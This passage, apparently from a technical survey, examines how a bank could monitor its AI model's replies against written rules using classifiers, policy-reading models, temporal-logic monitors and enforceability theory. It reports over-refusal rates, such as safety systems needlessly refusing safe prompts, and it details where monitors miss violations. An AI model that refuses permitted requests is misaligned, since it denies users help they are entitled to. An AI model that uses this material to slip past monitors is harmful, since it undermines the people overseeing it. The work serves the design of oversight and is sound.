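Both columns use the same weights. The better mode depends on the benchmark because the people who labelled the two benchmarks had different policies, so the bank couldn't learn much about R3 from a high score on either.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, mostly from Bloomberg, listed risks specific to finance and ran existing open guardrails on data from people who had tried to provoke those risks. The guardrails missed most of the risks. The researchers also point out that a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons accepts specialised advice, including financial advice, if it comes with a disclaimer. R3 makes no exception for disclaimers, so a classifier trained to the MLCommons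 standard could pass replies that R3 forbids.

HaloGuard is newer and has a category for regulated professional advice, but it checks only prompts. A customer may reasonably ask "Should I buy this fund?", and R3 restricts how the assistant may answer, so the bank would still have to train its own classifier.

The bank would also have to keep that classifier up to date. If it joined the UK's new regime for targeted support, some recommendations would move from the forbidden list to the permitted one. Editing the constitution might take an afternoon, but the change would have no effect until the bank had generated new examples, retrained the classifier and reset its threshold. With a model that reads the policy each time it checks a reply, the bank would only have to edit the text.

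## The case for policies in plain language that a model reads

A bank's compliance department already writes its rules in English. A policy-reading model is a language model that receives rules like these together with the content to check, so nobody has to turn them into patterns, formulas or training data first.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) argues for this approach by comparing it with trained classifiers. If an exception rarely comes up in the labelled examples, a classifier probably won't learn it, while a policy-reading model receives the exception as text. OpenAI recommends such models when harms change quickly, when a topic is too subtle for a small classifier, when a company has too few examples to train on, or when explainable labels matter more than speed. R3, the ban on personalised investment advice, is subtle, and few banks will have thousands of labelled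 breaches.

Because an edit takes effect with the next reply, the bank can also test different wordings. *Optimizing our Policy Optimizers* (2026), from Zentropi, the company behind the CoPE models, describes a tool that drafts many revisions of a policy and tries each one on labelled examples without retraining. The bank would still want some labelled replies to test the policy, but it should need far fewer than it would to train a model.

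### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. The larger has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them at a time. OpenAI says it fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip. Both models are open implementations of a method OpenAI developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. To train that tool, OpenAI gave a model written policies and content to label, and used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched those of human experts. The model learns to work from a policy to a verdict, so it can also apply policies it has never seen.

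Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows a developer putting the model's policy in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the operator's instructions. The model then writes out its reasoning and ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The operator can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high. Because the verdict is a word rather than a score, the bank can't make the monitor stricter by moving a threshold and has to edit the policy instead.

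### A written policy for R3

LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models locally, has a template with key terms, a list of violations and a list of permitted content. The bank could follow it for R3 and add a few borderline examples:

```
R3: PERSONALISED INVESTMENT ADVICE
Judge the assistant's reply. Use the customer's messages as context.
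End with VIOLATION or SAFE.

"Investment" means a fund, share, bond or other product that can lose value. "Recommendation" means anything a reasonable customer would take as a suggestion to buy, sell, keep or switch an investment.

A reply violates the policy if it makes a recommendation about a particular investment and either presents it as suitable for this customer or takes the customer's circumstances into account. The investment is particular if the reply or the customer names it. A reply that meets these conditions violates the policy even if it includes a disclaimer.

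DOES NOT VIOLATE
- Explaining how kinds of investment work or differ
- Giving general warnings about risk
- Telling customers what they already own

EXAMPLES
"People like you tend to buy this product."            VIOLATION
"You should invest only what you can afford to lose."  SAFE
"Fraudsters target people like you."                   SAFE
```

Suppose a customer writes, "I retire in two years. Is the UK Shares Fund still right for me?" The assistant drafts this reply: "Share funds can fall sharply, and many people move out of them as they approach retirement."

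The reply names no investment, but the customer did, so the policy treats the reply as about the UK Shares Fund. A reasonable customer who had asked this question would take "many people move out of them" as a suggestion to sell, even though it describes other people's behaviour. The words "as they approach retirement" also match the customer's circumstances. The exclusion for risk warnings covers the first half of the sentence but not the second, so the correct verdict is "VIOLATION". If the customer had only asked how share funds work, the same reply would be "SAFE".

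If the bank later joined the UK's targeted support regime, it could add a line permitting any suggestion on its approved list and paste the list below it. The reply above would then pass if its suggestion were on the list.

Writing such a policy is difficult. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and it offers ready-made policies on subjects such as dangerous challenges. So the compliance department's existing manual may need a lot of rewriting before a model can use it.

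The amount of detail matters too. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that stops coding agents from leaking sensitive data. The paper tests several forms of the same policy with one model, each on 927 prompts. The model was right 96.8% of the time with the full prose version, 90.7% with a JSON version and 64.6% with a single line. It got 61.4% with irrelevant text in place of the policy, so the single line hardly helped. This is only one model and one policy, but it suggests that AWS's limit of 200 characters for a topic definition may be too short.

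### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates the models on an internal test with several policies at once and on two public datasets. The public datasets are a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a collection of users' messages to a chatbot.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
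| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Much of the gap between the 46.3% and the 82.9% comes from the scoring. In the internal test, a text counts as correct only if the model's verdicts match the reference labels under every policy supplied. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on each of 15 policies and its mistakes are independent. It will get all 15 right for 0.95¹⁵, or 46.3%, of texts. OpenAI didn't publish the number of policies, so the real accuracy per policy could be higher or lower than 95%. The F1 scores involve only one decision per text. A bank that checks R3 alone also makes one decision per reply, so it shouldn't expect to be wrong more than half the time.

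Comparing models within the internal test is more informative. The extra training on applying policies raised gpt-oss-120b's score by almost 14 points and put it slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking, which was probably much larger.

The ToxicChat figures depend on the policy as well as the model, because OpenAI wrote a short prompt for that test based on its own rules. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports F1 scores of only 0.51 to 0.61 on ToxicChat for five newer guards, the largest with 15 billion parameters. Differences in set-up may explain much of the gap between the two sets of figures.

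OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests considering such a classifier for more complex risks. A bank that already had that many labelled replies might lose accuracy by switching to a model that reads a written policy.

### Tests from outside OpenAI

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test, built from 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including specialised advice. It pairs each conversation with three policies. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The second has about 29 and adds exceptions and conditional requirements. The third rewrites the rules using invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows. The model must name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

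| Exact matches | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Strict scoring can't explain the second column, because it applies equally to both ways of asking. With the whole policy in the prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard got almost nothing right once the rules had exceptions. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and organised the relevant context beforehand, its score rose to 42.3%. So it could apply most rules, but had great difficulty working out how the rules in a long policy affect one another. The bank should therefore check R3 in a separate prompt, with the exclusions close to the rule.

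Two of the common errors would matter for R3. Models matched key words without checking who was speaking or whether the statement was negated, so a reply that says "ignore anyone who claims that people like you tend to buy this product" might be flagged. They also applied exceptions too readily after seeing one related phrase, so "can fall sharply" in the retirement example could lead a model to excuse the whole reply as a risk warning. More reasoning helps with complicated policies. On a looser score that tolerates a few wrong rules, GPT-5.5 scored higher at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and 14.5 points on policies with invented concepts.

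Language models wrote the conversations and policies in this test, and three models set the labels by majority vote. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled, so some apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. The results date from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained models specifically to respond to changes in a policy. Some training examples change the policy, such as a threshold or an exception, while keeping the agent's record the same, and others change what the agent did under the same policy. They tested several models on their own data, AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench, a test by the developers of a rival model, DynaGuard. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

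| Model | AdaptiveSafety: accuracy | AdaptiveSafety: violations caught | AdaptiveSafety: false positive rate | DynaBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 82.2% | 3.2% | 76.8% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 88.2% | 23.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 93.8% | 41.6% | 83.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 73.0% | 44.8% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 58.9% | 26.2% | 8.4% | 51.9% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each beat the other on the test their own developers built, so the bank shouldn't put much weight on either result until it has tried the models on its own policy. AdaGuard-8B named exactly the right rules in 77.1% of AdaptiveSafety cases, far above anything in SafePyramid, but the two tests use different data. DynaBench is probably a poor guide to R3 because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, its rules often resemble "Never use emojis", which is much easier to check than whether a reply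 is a recommendation.

Whether an agent has broken a rule can also depend on one verb. Under Feng and colleagues' definition of the task, a failed tool call breaks a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it. Under R2, the agent must never "send" money to an unapproved payee, so a prose version should specify whether a rejected transfer counts. The prompt would also need to include the record of approvals, and models are less reliable at judging long sequences of actions.

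### Whether an edit changes the verdicts

Editing a policy may not change a model's verdicts. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard was given the policy but still applied its built-in categories, and it caught only about 2% of the violations in DynaBench. Models that reason freely can have a milder form of this problem. *LPG* warns that they tend to skim the policy and fall back on ideas of safety from their training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image guardrails by applying different rules to the same picture, and found that existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the changed policy.

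This is most likely to cause trouble when the bank relaxes a rule. A model trained to treat financial advice as risky might keep flagging targeted support suggestions after the policy permits them. To reduce this problem, Zentropi trains its models on contradictory policies. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduces a model that scores 0.766 on the company's own benchmark of how well models follow supplied rules, up from 0.634 for its predecessor. On the same benchmark, Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) reports 0.777 for GPT-5.4, 0.516 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.045 for Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta. A strong general model evidently doesn't always follow a policy closely. The bank can test a model by running the same replies through it before and after a policy edit and looking for verdicts that should have changed but didn't.

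### The price of reading the policy every time

OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and demanding to run on everything a large platform publishes. In some of the company's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power. The bank's costs would be much smaller. If each of its 10,000 daily checks took 1,000 tokens of policy and conversation, the bank would pay $25 a day for GPT-5.4 or 10 cents for CoPE-B-S1 at the prices Zentropi lists, not counting any charge for the reasoning GPT-5.4 writes.

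Delay is the bigger problem. OpenAI sometimes lets the user see the output while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, and steps in afterwards if necessary. For R3, the customer may have read the advice by then.

Newer "decision models" save time by leaving out the written reasoning. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) describe one, PolicyLM-1.7B, in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. It reads a policy and returns scores between 0 and 1 for several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. CoPE-B-S1 is similar, and can process a fixed policy once and reuse the result for each new message. Checks on agents can also be faster. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) report an average of 1.33 seconds of checking per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a fine-tuned language model acting as judge.

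With a score, the bank can set a threshold again, but it loses the written explanation, which OpenAI offers as a reason to use these models but which may not be reliable. *SingGuard* (2026) lets the operator choose among three modes. The fast mode returns only a label and category, the slow mode works through the policy rule by rule, and the hybrid mode stops early when the model's confidence is high. The bank could use the fast mode for routine replies about opening hours and the slow mode whenever a customer mentions a fund.

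## The case for combining policy languages

No single policy language suits all three of the bank's rules. A pattern with a checksum can enforce R1 (card numbers) and a temporal formula can enforce R2 (unapproved payees), but R3 (personalised investment advice) needs a model that can interpret a sentence. Supporters of combining languages argue that the bank should write each rule in the language that suits it. The bank can also split a single rule between languages if one part concerns meaning and another concerns the order of events.

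The bank can run several monitors side by side on every reply, or run them in sequence so that the first determines what the second checks. It can also have a model supply the basic facts that a formal rule is applied to.

### Blocking when either monitor fires, or only when both do

If the monitors enforce different rules, a reply must pass all of them, and their false positives add up. Three monitors that each wrongly block 1% of permitted replies would together block about 3% if their mistakes were independent. They also can't catch one another's misses, because a pattern for card numbers doesn't match investment advice.

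Two monitors for the same rule give the bank a choice. Suppose it checks R3 with both a trained classifier and a policy-reading model, and each misses 10% of forbidden replies and blocks 1% of permitted ones. As before, 100 of the day's 10,000 replies are forbidden. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, both miss the same forbidden reply 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. The other figures follow in the same way:

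| The bank blocks when | Miss rate | False positive rate | Forbidden replies blocked | Permitted replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only monitor fires | 10% | 1% | 90 | 99 |
| Either of two fires | 1% | 1.99% | 99 | 197 |
| Both of two fire | 19% | 0.01% | 81 | 1 |
| At least two of three fire | 2.8% | 0.03% | 97 | 3 |

With two monitors, the bank can lower one error rate only by raising the other. A third monitor of the same quality would improve both if the monitors' errors were independent, but that is hard to achieve. Two models trained on similar text may well miss the same unusual phrase. If the second monitor also misses half of the first one's ten misses, blocking when either fires lets five forbidden replies through, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent. This risk favors combining different policy languages, since a pattern and a language model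 tend to fail for different reasons.

Blocking when either monitor fires also preserves soundness. If the formula for R2 catches every unapproved payment, adding a poor classifier may cause unnecessary blocks but can't cause a miss. If both monitors had to fire, an unapproved payment would go through whenever the classifier missed it.

Running the monitors in sequence mainly saves computation. If both must fire, the second monitor has to check only the 189 replies that the first one flagged, but if either is enough, it has to check the 9,811 that the first one passed. A first monitor that takes little computation therefore saves a lot only if the bank accepts the violations it misses, which is why the first stage of a classifier cascade needs a low threshold.

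### Formal rules that use a model's labels

The rule against giving investment advice before a qualified adviser has joined the chat is a short example:

`¬advice W adviser`

The bank's software records when an adviser joins, and a model labels each message as *advice* or not. Progression, the rewriting method for temporal formulas, uses these records and labels to track whether an adviser has joined and check the policy, so the model only has to interpret each message.

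OpenAI used a similar division of labour for training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a grader model estimated the probability that a statement about a response was true, such as "the response criticises the user for asking". Written rules then ranked the response as ideal, less good or unacceptable. *R²-Guard* (2024) applied logic to the scores of guardrail classifiers. One of its rules states that instructions for self-harm count as self-harm, and another that self-harm is unsafe. Developers can add a category by editing the rules.

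Later systems added rules about time. *ShieldAgent* (2025) uses temporal logic to check agents' actions, and TemporalGuard, which the survey *SoK* (2026) describes, converts chat messages into facts and checks rules that refer to earlier messages. But a formal rule doesn't make the whole monitor exact. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that some guardrails meant to be deterministic still rely on a language model to write or apply the rules.

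### TRAC compared with model judges

Alamdari and colleagues tested this design against language models that judged whole logs by themselves. In their system, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a language model labels each step of a log, and progression applies the rules to those labels.

The logs came from language-model agents working in three text environments. In the first, an agent planned truck deliveries of 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 3 before package 2. The second was a cooking game with four rules, one of which allowed the agent to take the knife only if it cut something within the next four steps. The third was a simulated science lab with five rules, including a requirement to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them.

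The researchers compared TRAC with three kinds of judge. One received the log and the rules in English. Another also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule. The third received those examples and a list of the facts that were true at each step, with no labelling errors. The score was F1, averaged over 40 runs.

TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Small labelling models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, did better with TRAC than the largest judges did alone. Giving judges the correct facts did not reliably help, so they probably had more trouble working out what a sequence of events implied than recognising the events.

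The scoring favoured TRAC somewhat. The researchers determined the correct answers by running TRAC itself with perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. The judges read English versions of the rules, so any difference between the English and the formula counted against them.

One such difference comes from the version of TRAC used in the test, which restarts a rule after each violation so that it can find further ones. Suppose a rule allows one transfer per session and the assistant makes three. The monitor flags the second transfer and starts again, so it treats the third as the first. A judge that sensibly flagged the third would lose points. (A bank that blocks the second transfer and keeps the old formula avoids this problem.)

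The judges' prompt also asked for one verdict per action, without written reasoning, and the strongest models in the study date from 2025. Newer models allowed to write out their reasoning might come closer to TRAC.

### How distance and quantity affect judges

To find out why judges failed, Alamdari and colleagues wrote artificial logs in which recognising events was trivial. A typical step listed a red oval, the number 19 and a deer. The details were random, so a model couldn't predict the next step the way it might predict that a payment follows an invoice. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

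The simple rule required one event and, at some later step, another. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 acceptable paths, each a sequence of events. The researchers then varied three things:

| What they varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models got worse from a gap of about 10 and fell almost to guessing, while frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too |
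| Number of rules, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, most clearly for smaller models | Frontier models got worse too |
| Number of facts at each step | Smaller models got worse, while frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models got worse too |

TRAC wasn't included because it makes no mistakes on such rules if the labels are correct. For the bank, the first row means that a small model might miss an approval 50 messages before the payment, even if it would notice one in the previous message. A strong model could probably handle R2 for one payee, but the bank has little reason to take the risk when a formula can keep track of the approval.

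The researchers gave judges seven kinds of rule in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula attached. None of the three wordings reliably improved accuracy across models and rules. A formula apparently helps much more when a program runs it than when a language model reads it.

### Intervening before a violation

A monitor that tracks what each rule still requires can also warn an agent before it breaks a rule. Before each action, an extended version of TRAC has the agent's model generate several possible continuations of up to three steps. If too many of them break a rule, the monitor can generate five candidate actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, remind the agent in English what the rule still requires, or hand the next action to a copy of the model that has been given only the rules and not the task.

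Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one method reduced violations, and the agents completed about as much of their tasks as before. But the best method varied, so the bank would have to try all three on its own assistant. The researchers chose not to test agents so capable that they rarely broke the rules, and such agents would have less to gain from these methods.

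None of these methods guarantees compliance. For R2, the bank would still need to block any unapproved payment the assistant attempted, but a reminder could save the customer from seeing a refused transfer.

### When the labels are wrong

TRAC's soundness theorem assumes perfect labels. The labelling models in the study were good, but not perfect:

| Labelling model | Deliveries | Cooking | Science lab |
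|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Larger models were no better at labelling the deliveries, perhaps because some facts, such as whether part of the truck is empty, depend on earlier actions.

Even 99% accuracy may be too low for a long conversation. Suppose a rule forbids some event outright, and the labeller wrongly reports that event in 1% of steps, independently. A compliant run of *n* steps escapes a false alarm only if every label is correct, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

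```
1 − (1 − 0.01)^n
```

A labeller that errs on 1% of steps would flag about 63% of compliant 100-step runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To flag only 1% of them, it could err on only about one step in 10,000. TRAC could still score well in the experiments because F1 counted individual verdicts, so one false alarm among many correct verdicts barely lowered the score. A bank that ended the conversation at the first alarm would cut short most of its long conversations.

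Label errors can also make the monitor miss violations. Suppose the labeller wrongly reports *approve* in 1% of steps, and the assistant tries to pay Bob after 50 steps without any approval. There is about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) that the monitor will allow the payment because of at least one false approval.

Real errors are rarely independent. A labeller that misreads one phrase will probably misread it every time, so its mistakes will cluster in the conversations that contain the phrase. If all the errors fell in the same 1% of conversations, only those conversations would have false alarms. The bank therefore needs to measure errors per conversation as well as per message.

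The monitor can also avoid many errors by using a model only where it has to. It can get *pay*, *approve*, *remove* and *adviser* from the bank's own records, so only *advice* needs a model. If the monitor responds to *advice* by offering to bring in an adviser instead of blocking the output, a false alarm inconveniences the customer much less.

### Passing probabilities to the logic

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its rules a probability for each fact, which preserves uncertainty that a yes-or-no label would leave out. For each fact, the system compares the probabilities that a language model gives to the next words "True" and "False". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the fact gets a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. ProbLog, a logic language that handles probabilities, then computes the probability that a reply breaks each rule.

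In one case, a user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the chatbot refused. The labeller assigned a probability of 0.867 that the reply was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. A refusal in a harmless context counts as an unnecessary refusal, and multiplying the two probabilities gives about 0.54, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system instructed the chatbot to answer.

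Multiplying the probabilities treats the facts as independent, which could let violations of R3 pass. Suppose a reply has a 0.9 probability of concerning a particular investment, 0.7 of being a recommendation and 0.7 of taking the customer's circumstances into account. The product is 0.44, so the reply passes even though each condition is more likely true than false. But a reply that takes someone's circumstances into account is more likely to be a recommendation, so the real probability of a violation may be well above 0.44. Chatterji and colleagues also acknowledge that the labeller's probabilities aren't calibrated, so a fact scored at 0.7 may not be true 70% of the time.

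The evaluation used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. All four methods ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-3, and a separate model scored the final answers.

| Method | Safe prompts refused or needlessly limited | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy in the chatbot's own prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
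| Model judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge but caused 23 more unnecessary refusals, so it was stricter but not clearly better. A judge with a stricter prompt might have reached a similar balance, and the benchmark is too small to determine whether PL-Guard would still have an advantage.

The system does make mistakes easier to locate. In one case, a user asked how to get another person's official record, and the labeller assigned a probability of only 0.060 to the request being harmful and 0.107 to the reply being harmful. ProbLog correctly multiplied these to get 0.006, so the answer went through. Chatterji and colleagues concluded that the labeller needed more specific facts to look for, such as whether the record belonged to someone else and whether the user had permission. Increasing the number of facts from 4 to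 16 cut harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5%, but increasing it to 24 brought no further improvement.

### Turning a prose policy into a program

Someone still has to decide which facts to label and how to combine them. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, have language models do this work in advance. Their system converts a prose policy into a short program made up of narrow questions for a small model, exact functions for tasks such as finding or counting text, and ordinary code that combines the answers. A program for R3 might look like this:

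```
products = bank products named in the customer's question or the reply
if there are no products:                                SAFE
if the model says the reply doesn't suggest buying,
   selling, keeping or switching:                        SAFE
if the model says the reply presents a product as
   suitable, or uses the customer's circumstances:       VIOLATION
otherwise:                                               SAFE
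```

If a customer asked, "Should I keep the UK one?", this program would wrongly pass the reply "Yes, it suits someone your age" because neither message names a product. SCOPE looks for such gaps by having language models write examples on which the program and the policy are likely to disagree. Each example targets either a single question or the whole program. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, labels each example using the full policy, and other instances of the model revise the program. Here they might replace the search for product names with another question.

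Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four tasks. The Coaching task is to check an automated critic's verdicts on fitness messages. The Escalation task is to decide whether a support agent escalated exactly when the customer had raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. The Plan task is to check a short plan inside a very long agent record, and the Tile-match task is to work out which items on a financial dashboard a user means. The scores are accuracy, except for Tile-match, where the score is the overlap between the chosen items and the correct ones.

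| Model and method | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy | 60% | 56% | 59% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE program | 85% | 82% | 87% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, same programs | 78% | 91% | 86% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, whole policy | 94% | 89% | 89% | 82% |

The programs greatly improved the smallest model's results and worked with a different model without any changes. Verdicts were also steadier. Over five runs of Tile-match, DeepSeek and a large Qwen model running the programs changed their answers on 5% to 7% of samples, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were given the whole policy. But DeepSeek and Qwen wrote out their reasoning and the other two did not, so the programs may not account for the whole difference. Steadier verdicts are also not necessarily correct, because a program that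 contains the wrong question will produce consistently wrong answers.

SCOPE offers no formal guarantee, because the only check on a program is a strong model's interpretation of the policy. If Claude Opus 4.8 misinterpreted the bank's definition of a recommendation, the search would build that error into the program.

The advantage also shrinks as the model running the program improves. Moving from the weakest of three models to the strongest raised the average score by 26 points with the best tuned prompts for the whole policy, but by only 9 with SCOPE, because the weakest model was already doing well. For Coaching with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest model, the search ended with a single question and no decomposition, and accuracy still rose from 87% to 93%.

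## Which policies can be enforced exactly

A more expressive language lets the bank state more rules, but it may not let a monitor enforce more of them without mistakes. Plain English can express all three of the bank's rules, while a regular expression can express only R1, the ban on card numbers, without help from other software. But English can also express rules such as "Never recommend a fund that will lose money", which is clear but would require knowledge of the future to enforce.

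Computer scientists studied exact enforcement long before chatbots. Most of their results hold however the policy is worded, because they concern what the monitor can observe, which actions it can stop, and whether an algorithm can recognise a violation.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered a monitor that watches one run of a program and halts the program just before a violation. The paper defines a policy very broadly. A program has a set of possible runs, and a policy may accept or reject any such set. The argument then narrows this down in three steps, where P(s) means that the run s is acceptable:

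```
1. The program satisfies the policy  ⇔  P(s) for every possible run s
2. not P(t)  ⇒  not P(t followed by s), for every s
3. not P(s)  ⇒  not P(first i steps of s), for some i
```

An output monitor sees only the current run and can't compare it with others, so any policy it enforces must be reducible to a test on individual runs.

Step 2 holds because the monitor can base its decisions only on the run so far. Suppose a partial run t is unacceptable, but some longer run that begins with t is acceptable. The program might stop after t, so the monitor has to prevent t, which also prevents the longer run. The monitor can therefore be exact only if every continuation of an unacceptable run is unacceptable too.

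Step 3 holds because the monitor has to act at some point. If a run is unacceptable, some finite part of it must already be unacceptable, or the monitor would wait forever.

Steps 2 and 3 together define a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can't exactly enforce any other kind of policy, whatever language the policy is written in. R2, the ban on paying unapproved payees, is a safety property, so this result doesn't rule out enforcing it exactly.

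"Every complaint is eventually answered" is not a safety property, for the same reason that "a company must eventually pay an invoice" is not one. A monitor that rejects a run while a complaint is unanswered also rules out the run in which the answer comes a minute later, but a monitor that keeps accepting such runs never rejects one in which no answer comes. Halting the assistant would also leave the complaint unanswered.

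The bank could enforce a related rule that forbids the assistant from doing anything after a complaint except answering it. Schneider gives a similar example in which a customer has paid a seller. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

### Rules that compare customers

"Customers are treated alike regardless of race" fails at step 1 because no test on single runs can express it. Suppose customers A and B differ only in race and ask for the same overdraft. A bank that approves both treats them alike, and so does a bank that refuses both, so the test has to accept both approval and refusal for each customer. But then it also passes a bank that approves A and refuses B, because it accepts each of that bank's runs.

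Some policies can be enforced by rewriting a program but not by watching it run. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider give the example of a policy that requires an untrusted program to behave exactly as it would if a secret file didn't exist. No monitor can enforce this by watching the program, but a rewriter can change the program so that every list of files it receives omits the secret one. The rewriter doesn't have to determine whether the original program would have broken the policy.

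The bank could similarly remove race from the records its assistant receives. If nothing else in the records revealed a customer's race, the assistant's decisions couldn't depend on it. But names and postcodes often reveal it, so the bank would have to remove or disguise those too, and the assistant needs some of that information to do its job.

Another option is to let the monitor see several runs. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) studies policies that relate runs to one another, called hyperproperties, and shows that an exact enforcement mechanism exists if and only if the monitor has a winning strategy, meaning a way to keep the policy satisfied whatever happens next. Whether it has one depends on how the runs arrive. For example, if a bank must give applicants A and B the same answer and has already refused A, the monitor can only make sure that B is refused too, even if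 approving both would have been better.

Fairness researchers often treat many decisions as one long run. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) describes monitors that intervene in a sequence of decisions to keep it fair, with high probability in the short term and a guarantee in the limit. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) maps which combinations of fairness measure, time horizon and system a monitor can handle, and marks some as infeasible. Such a monitor might keep the bank's approval rates for two groups close. This differs from the original rule, since a bank with equal approval rates could still refuse a particular customer because of race.

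### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had been accepted, then release it only when the whole sequence satisfies the policy.

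Suppose the bank requires an audit entry after every payment. A halting monitor can't enforce this, because after each payment the assistant might still write the entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the assistant writes the entry, then release both. If the assistant never writes the entry, the automaton never releases the payment.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for renewal properties if an algorithm can check finite runs and doing nothing is allowed. A policy is a renewal property if an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. In the audit example, a valid run keeps returning to a point where every payment so far has its entry. Every safety property is a renewal property, but some renewal properties, such as the audit rule, are not safety properties.

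The monitor still can't enforce the complaint rule exactly. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a similar rule, that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program that always opens another resource before closing the last one may eventually close every resource, but never have all of them closed at once. Complaints at a busy bank overlap in the same way, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could release what it was holding. It also can't hold back the complaints, because they come from customers. It could insert automatic replies, but these would interrupt conversations in which the assistant was about to answer properly.

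Holding an action back also fails if the next step depends on its effect. If a monitor holds back an email, for example, no reply will arrive. If the audit entry had to include a reference number that the payment system issues only after paying, the monitor would hold the payment until the entry was written, but the entry couldn't be written until the payment was made.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that use tools. Its monitor is a gate, which must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect and can't hold it for later. Such a gate can't exactly enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because if it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that might have been valid. Letting the gate replace actions doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.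 Many monitors on tool calls work like this gate, so they can't enforce every policy that edit automata can.

### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

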